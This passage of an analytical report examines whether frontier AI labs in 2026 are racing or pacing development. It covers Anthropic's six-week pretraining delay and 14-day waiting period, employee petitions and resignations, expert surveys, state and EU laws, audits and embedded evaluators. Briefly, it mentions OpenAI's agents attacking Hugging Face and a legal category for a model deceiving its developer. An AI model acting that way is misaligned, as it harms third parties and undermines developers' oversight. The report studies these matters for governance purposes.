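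- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing.
- Elon Musk of xAI and Google's leaders supported a slowdown, but Martin's account mentions no specific promise from them.

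None of these promises limits how fast a company may develop AI. Evaluators can make it easier to see what a lab is doing, and a later listing may leave OpenAI with less money for chips, but both companies could keep training at full speed. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), published three days later, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast OpenAI moved. This nearly matches the definition of the careful path, but a company can say it without slowing down.

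Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, much like the trap that Askell and colleagues described. He adds that the stock market discourages the companies from slowing down, and AI stocks fell in the days after the statements. The fall didn't directly hurt Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither was listed yet.

Anthropic kept releasing models that autumn, including Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's September pause began with an incident eight days after the statements. The first training delay that a company presented as voluntary came eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

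### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This may slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay does, because it takes people away from capability research for longer. But an outsider can't tell what share of those teams' effort has moved without knowing how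 large the teams are.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters for misuse. Its existing models stayed on sale.

Amodei also introduced a *waiting period*, a fixed time during which a new model may not be used to make later models more capable. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, so Anthropic's wait is 16% to 23% as long as the one he recommends. One would expect this from a lab that wants to go slower but won't go much slower than its rivals. By this report's definitions, such a lab is nearer the competitive path, even if its chief executive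 is sincere.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that day with an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions no new delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that the situation needed someone who could do something about it, implying that Altman could.

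### How much time a delay buys

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei compares the delay with the gap between companies, whereas the forecasters ask when dangerous AI will arrive.

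Suppose the leading lab stops all its work for $d$ days, its nearest rival is $r$ days behind, and the rival carries on at the same speed. The date at which anyone first reaches a given capability then moves by

$$\min(d,r)$$

If the leading lab is four weeks ahead and pauses for six, it ends up two weeks behind its rival, and the capability arrives four weeks later. If the two labs are level, the one that pauses falls six weeks behind, and the capability arrives no later than it would have. In both cases, the company that pauses loses six weeks of added revenue from the new model. By Willison's estimate of its revenue in July, Anthropic takes in about $7.5 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay would cost Anthropic roughly $750 million.

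Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods to use when the big run starts in January. In the AI Futures Project's model, this kind of catching up recovers all but about 6% of the lost time.

Waiting periods work differently because they recur, so a lab that observes one always does its research with slightly out-of-date models. Suppose a lab's research speed depends on its best available model and doubles every 90 days. A 14-day wait then makes research about 10% slower at any given moment. If the speed doubles every 30 days, the same wait makes research 28% slower. A waiting period therefore slows research most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is also when extra time for safety work is likely to be most valuable.

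Lifland gives the group's median estimates for both kinds of measure. The milestones in the last two rows are AI that can do all AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | The milestones arrive about 2 weeks and 4 weeks later |
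| A 60- to 90-day wait | The milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain, because each is the middle of a wide range of outcomes. They also rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's own wait covers only models that advance the frontier, so labs could weaken a similar rule by improving their models in many small steps. A rival that doesn't wait might also reach both milestones first.

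Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate. It could be a large one if progress depends more on big pretraining runs than the model assumes. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 is some reason to suspect that it does. Even then, the delay can't move the date by more than about six weeks unless Anthropic extends it or other labs slow down too. The AI Futures Project favours a far longer slowdown, so it has some reason to find Anthropic's delay inadequate. But it judged the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and welcomed it as practice for longer ones.

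### Why Anthropic might have done it

| Explanation for the November delay | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere caution | Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety work, and no incident forced the delay | It continued smaller-scale research and chose a wait far shorter than the one it recommends | Whether it extends the delay when its safety work falls short, even after a rival's launch |
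| Reaction to an incident | Anthropic's August pause and both of OpenAI's followed incidents | Amodei denies it | Dated records of the decision and of what Anthropic knew at the time |
| Commercial or stock-market motives | Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day | A later model gives customers time to switch to a rival | Training schedules and records of chip use from before the announcement |
| An attempt to shape regulation | Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing legislation | He also supports stricter state laws and keeping companies liable for harm | Whether Anthropic lobbies for rules that would constrain it as much as its rivals, and slows down if they fail |

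More than one of these explanations may be true. The same chief executive can be frightened by an incident, want a law passed and welcome a rise in the share price.

Amodei's denial also doesn't address Anthropic's work on cryptography. Nolan reports that, over the weekend before the announcement, rumours spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such a discovery is not a safety incident, so it could have led Anthropic to tighten its security without making Amodei's statement false. No public evidence shows that it did, and Anthropic may have made its decision before the discovery.

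The rise in Anthropic's shares is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks. The shares were up about 7% when the market opened. They closed at $106.45, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days, after raising a record $81 billion. Investors may have liked the delay, but they may also have been reacting to the rumours, or have concluded that a model worth delaying must be very powerful. Anthropic also had little reason to count on a rise, because AI stocks had fallen in September.

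A different commercial explanation, that the pause suited Anthropic's training schedule, is harder to dismiss. In the LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models, in which case it could have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. Investors could also sue a listed company that misled them about its plans. Both are reasons to doubt that the pause is a complete sham, but neither would reveal whether Anthropic had timed a real pause for its own convenience.

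How much an observer should infer from the delay depends heavily on whether it fell in a natural gap between training runs. Suppose a careful lab would announce a six-week delay without an incident with probability 0.3, and a racing lab with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and an observer who started at even odds should put 75% on the careful path. But if the delay fell in a natural gap, a racing lab could make the same announcement with almost no loss of progress. If that raises the racing lab's probability to 0.25, the observer should put only about 55% on the careful path. An embedded evaluator could largely resolve the question by comparing the original training schedule with what Anthropic's chips did in December.

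The timing also fits the explanation about regulation, because the six weeks end shortly after a new Congress takes office. But Amodei's proposals are some evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to win easy rules. He argues that states should generally be free to go further than federal law and that complying with a new law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic's strategy but strongly agrees with both positions. A company that wanted only a weak national rule would have argued against them. However, a rich company can still benefit from strict rules if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them.

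The commenter RogerDearnaley suggests that Anthropic may have been able to wait because its rivals had slowed. In his view, OpenAI's safety problems had delayed it by a similar amount that autumn, and Chinese labs were falling further behind. If that is why Anthropic felt able to stop, its rivals were still setting its pace, and it would probably hurry again once they recovered. Anthropic's safety policy supports this reading, since one of its commitments to delay ends when the company loses a significant lead.

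January may be a better test. Anthropic could extend the delay after a competitor releases a stronger model, which would be a far bigger sacrifice than the first six weeks and hard to explain as publicity. Starting on time would also fit the careful path if Anthropic published evidence that its security and alignment had improved enough. If a rival launches a model and Anthropic then starts early or on time without such evidence, competition becomes the more likely explanation. Outsiders could judge the decision more easily if Anthropic published specific targets before January, because it could not then adjust them to fit the start date.

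## What insiders and surveyed experts say

People who work at an AI lab sometimes know why it hurried or waited. Release dates and training records can show that it did, but they rarely show the reason. In the second half of 2026, more than a thousand lab employees signed a public statement about the pace of AI, and a few resigned and publicly gave their reasons.

### The petition

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A list saved that day shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

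The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society "may need the option to buy time", but that "intense competitive pressure" discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

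The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some doubted that a slowdown would work. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

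The letter's mild wording probably attracted more signatures but made each one less informative. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi defends that trade-off and quotes a critic of it, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who accused the signers of "softpedaling" a threat to civilisation.

The sentence about competitive pressure is the petition's best evidence of which path the industry is on. Praise of caution is weak evidence, because employees can offer it on either path and it makes their company look good. Admitting that competition discourages slowing down makes the company look worse, because it casts doubt on promises to put safety first. People in an industry on the careful path would have little reason to write it.

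The admission is still useful to the companies, because it gives each of them an excuse for not slowing down alone and strengthens the case for rules that would bind their rivals too. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the company evidently didn't find the sentence very damaging. The statement also gives no example of a lab cutting a test short or bringing a launch forward. It is good evidence that people inside the labs feel pressure to keep up, but weaker evidence of how any lab has responded.

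### "They could just stop"

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected the main objections to the request. Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is unfair to most signers, who are engineers and researchers without the power to stop anything. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

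Sinofsky's objection is stronger against Amodei, who runs a company. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks without waiting for its rivals, so a lab can slow down alone if it is willing to accept the losses. In Gan's model, a lone slowdown does some good, though much less than one that binds every lab. The claim that no lab can slow down alone is therefore best read as a claim about how much a lab would lose by doing so.

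Other critics suspect that large companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The petition is consistent with that motive, but OpenAI's lobbying fits it less well. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company that wanted regulation to hold back its rivals might have welcomed those audits. The lobbying is also a reason to discount OpenAI's endorsement of the petition, because the company was resisting checks that legislators had actually proposed.

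In a September open letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately rather than wait for Washington (New York State Assembly, 2026). But companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk antitrust liability, as former Anthropic safety researcher Joe Benton notes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).

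### Two resignations and a reply from inside

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, most of it at OpenAI, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

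Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Giving up that equity is a good reason to believe he meant what he said, although sincere people can be wrong. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This concession is probably reliable because it weakened his own case, though he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He still feared that Anthropic would compromise safety, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he was right, Anthropic's staff may have been overestimating their rivals, as American officials did during the missile gap.

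Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He said that people at the company really do believe AI could kill everyone, and put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger confirmed Coxon's account of the danger, but not the charge that Anthropic was irresponsible. His reply is valuable because he still worked there and had little to gain by embarrassing his employer.

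In Gan's model, labs would hurry even without a commercial prize if the risk were below 12%. Hubinger's estimate is close to that threshold and measures something slightly different, so it can't show that the prize is what drives Anthropic.

At OpenAI, Pachocki's stated belief and the company's conduct matched more closely. On 6 September, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Nine days earlier, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Training one more model is consistent with "for much longer", but the phrase would become harder to defend with each model after that.

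Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement and was about to join METR. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that many safety researchers feel their companies can't leave the race without handing it to less conscientious people. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes this as a trap rather than hypocrisy. That reading fits most of the testimony, but it doesn't make development any more careful, because a lab that continues out of distrust for its rivals still lets them set its pace.

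David Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned from the company in October. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He objected to its habit of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards when problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

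A spokesperson answered that OpenAI makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI had paused twice by then, but both pauses followed incidents, which is the trial and error that Robinson complained about. Robinson's account is strong evidence that safety was not setting OpenAI's pace, but weaker evidence that rivals were, because a company can also rush to please customers or investors.

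According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about Coxon. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

On 8 October, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier labs (Bengio, 2026). He grants that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI and wants to hire such people, so he has an interest in their decision.

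If many employees take his advice, the labs will lose some of the people most likely to object to a rushed launch or tell outsiders about it. The remaining staff would then look more content, even if the labs had become less careful.

### Who speaks, and who keeps quiet

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. A Lawfare article argued that the 2024 departures from OpenAI should be alarming in themselves, because someone who believes AI is deadly dangerous would give up a rare chance to make it safer only if the company had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. But Benton left for a job where he expected to make the labs more accountable. People can therefore leave because they see better opportunities elsewhere, and those who stay aren't necessarily satisfied, as Hubinger's case shows.

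Money and confidentiality also affect who speaks. In May 2024, journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity unless they promised not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the threat. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked the companies to stop enforcing such agreements against criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names.

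On the first day's list of signatories to the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, 76% gave their names. Two of their main employers had endorsed the petition, so this doesn't show that criticism had become safe. Criticising a particular launch is riskier. Bot Mutiny notes that by early October 2026, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. The company may have had good grounds, but the dismissals could still make other employees reluctant to talk.

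Worried people also choose where to work. thezvi quotes figures from the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

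Anthropic's share of signers was the highest of the three, probably because the company attracts people who already worry about AI and they found it easy to sign a statement their chief executive had signed. It doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic was the worst of the three. The shares are also too low to show what most employees think, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the petition.

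Resignations also need to be compared with the number of employees. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and 5 of them resign over safety in one year. A few years later it has 10,000 employees, and 20 resign. The number has quadrupled, but the rate has fallen from 0.5% to 0.2%. Someone who only counted news stories would think discontent was spreading.

Staff losses are sometimes best measured against a single team, because a number that is small for a large company can be a large share of that team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and later the lead author of *AI 2027*, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, a loss of nearly half.

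The reasons for departures matter as well as the number. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Those departures would be evidence of a race only if competition contributed to them. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over a deal with the Pentagon. When two senior people left xAI in February, their farewells sounded friendly, but Musk implied that he had pushed them out, according to Tech Brew (2026). A count can also miss a protest, as it would have missed Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos.

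### What surveyed experts think

Surveys can reach people who would never write an open letter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study that 272 experts completed in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers, and can then revise their own. The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

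The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% probability (95% confidence interval: 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than extinction.

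These ratings can't show whether AI developers are racing. The study defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts were judging the harm such a race might do. The raters were also specialists in the subject, who may worry about it more than others do. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the top five.

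The experts' estimate of the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, to about 7%, when they assumed that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell by less than half, to 12% each. This suggests that the experts saw racing as a problem people could do something about. But the researchers deliberately kept their description of the efforts brief, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another an international treaty.

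Fear of AI is also common outside the labs. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not wildly out of line with the field, although it covers only a decade.

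Researchers have also found wide support for pausing in principle. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Yet by July 2026, four leading labs had weakened their promises to pause in cases where a rival carries on. The statement that the experts endorsed did not mention such cases. An anonymous survey could test for race dynamics more directly by asking lab employees whether their lab had ever cut tests short because of a competitor's launch.

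## Laws, outside inspection and rivalry between states

Much of the evidence about AI labs depends on goodwill. Employees can decline to answer an anonymous survey, and a company can withhold a system card, give testers less time or rewrite its own safety policy. Laws and outside inspections can make it harder for companies to skip precautions, and can reveal evidence that they would not have chosen to publish.

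### From disclosure to limits on speed

The table ranks six mechanisms by how far they would make caution independent of a company's goodwill, starting with the weakest.

| Mechanism | What it would reveal | Where it exists | What still depends on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The limits a company sets itself, and when it changes them | California and, in part, the EU; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | What the limits are |
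| Incident reporting | Failures a company would rather keep quiet | The same places | Noticing an incident and classifying it honestly |
| Outside audit | Whether a company does what its policy promises | Illinois from 2028; voluntary under the White House Accord | The policy, and often the choice of auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company makes decisions while a model is still in development | Anthropic and, with less access, OpenAI, both voluntarily | How much the evaluators see, and for how long |
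| Power to block a release | Whether officials ever overrule a company | The EU; China, for public chatbots | Much of the evidence that officials rely on |
| Limits on speed | Whether a company waits when it would rather continue | No law described here; Anthropic has a voluntary 14-day wait | Honest records of training |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the Act's maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Anthropic would take in that much in about eight minutes at the revenue Willison estimated for July. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

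California lets each company write its own framework, so a company can weaken a promise without breaking the law. But it has to publish the new version with its reasons, and it risks a fine if it makes false statements about following the framework. This makes a framework more credible than a promise with no legal consequences. The largest developers must also send state officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public doesn't see these summaries, but they cover the period before release, when outsiders know least.

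What companies must report depends on how the law defines an incident. Most of California's categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, although one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so it isn't clear that California required a report. Reports can also rise either because there are more accidents or because companies are more honest.

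The European Union's AI Act goes further. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the Act's binding duties and significant penalties with the lighter American approach. The Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and restrict or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or nearly $2 billion on revenue of $65 billion. A company that sells in Europe can't escape these rules by rewriting its own policy, but the officials who enforce them still get much of their information from the company.

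Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor can establish whether and when a company ran the tests it promised, but a company that promises very little can pass easily.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes similar checks but has no legal force. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump told reporters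 that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

The September text had no dates. In December, the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

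As with system cards, a missed deadline would be more informative than a met one. It would be even more useful to know what happens when an auditor finds a serious fault just before a launch.

### Evaluators inside the building

Embedded evaluators can watch a company make decisions, whereas an annual audit reviews them afterwards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees, and calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace. The evaluators could establish, for example, whether managers dropped a test the day after a rival's launch, and what reason the managers gave at the time.

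Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture helps its clients adopt Claude, so its independence is less clear than METR's.

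EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, as it did with METR's October assessment. Readers can't see all the evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't profit from a quicker launch.

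OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November and presented them as meeting its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the agreements may meet those commitments and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that they fall short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI calls this the first phase, so it might still expand the arrangement.

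Access alone doesn't give evaluators influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little effect on development decisions. Apollo is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so it has an interest in strong terms for evaluators, but Boeing's employees with safety duties had the same problem.

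### Who can stop a model, and who can slow one

A government that can block a release doesn't have to rely on the company to act on an evaluator's warning. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the US government this power, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter the use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

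Current American policy rejects mandatory licensing. Levi and colleagues explain that Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government testing and expressly ruled out using the order to create licensing or permit requirements. New York's legislature came closer in 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban.

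None of these rules limits how fast a company may develop AI. SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, the EU's AI Act and the White House Accord do not cap computing power, require a gap between models or make a company wait before using a new model for research. Testing and recalls can delay sales, but a lab can keep training in the meantime. Gan's conclusion that the Accord will not slow the race applies to the laws too, for much the same reason.

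In November, Amodei asked for legislation that would change this, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Such a law would make a lab's slowness poor evidence about its intentions, because a reckless lab would have to slow down too. Observers would instead have to look for breaches, attempts to exploit loopholes, and precautions beyond what the law required.

### What companies ask for and what they lobby against

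All the leading American labs have endorsed some kind of oversight. Their lobbying is often more informative than these endorsements, because it requires them to take a position on a specific proposal instead of on regulation in general.

OpenAI has the longest record of asking for regulation while opposing particular rules. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. A month later, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had argued to EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk. OpenAI replied that it had commented at the officials' request and supported the EU's goal of making AI safe. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and precautions against catastrophic harm, arguing that such rules should be federal. In May 2025, Altman told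 senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous."

OpenAI's preference for federal rules may be sincere, since fifty different state laws would be a real burden. If so, OpenAI should support a federal law with similar content, but the 2025 testimony suggests it doesn't. Altman may have changed his mind about the downsides of licensing. If he thought licensing would cause the United States to lose its lead, his reason was competitive.

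Bores's charge that OpenAI has fought state audit bills fits the same pattern. According to Axios, OpenAI says it is preparing safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. That policy would be useful, but it doesn't address the charge about audits.

Anthropic's record is more consistent, though not perfect. It asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047 by removing the state's power to act before harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Amodei explains that laws written in 2023 and 2024 were likely to create pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. Anthropic later supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and it promised substantial financial backing for its June proposals, including the one on testing.

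Critics could still attribute Amodei's call for a slower pace to self-interest. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he made it. A shared limit on the pace of development would help the leader keep its lead. A power to block dangerous models would suit the leader less, because its models would usually be the first dangerous enough to block. Anthropic's support for that power is therefore better evidence of caution than its support for pacing.

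The May draft of the executive order called for 90 days of government testing, which the final June order cut to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a bipartisan draft bill, also from June, that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. The labs' positions on that bill would be a good test of their stated preference for federal rules, because a company that wants strong federal rules should object if Congress overrides state audits without replacing them.

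A lab's lobbying position on one bill should change an observer's estimate only moderately. Suppose a careful lab would oppose a given audit bill with probability 0.3, because legislators often write clumsy bills, and a racing lab would oppose it with probability 0.6. If the lab opposes the bill, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and an observer who started at even odds should put 33% on the careful path.

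### Washington's record

American officials often describe AI as a contest with China. The official title of the government's 2025 AI plan begins "Winning the Race" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Trump responded to the labs' calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*.

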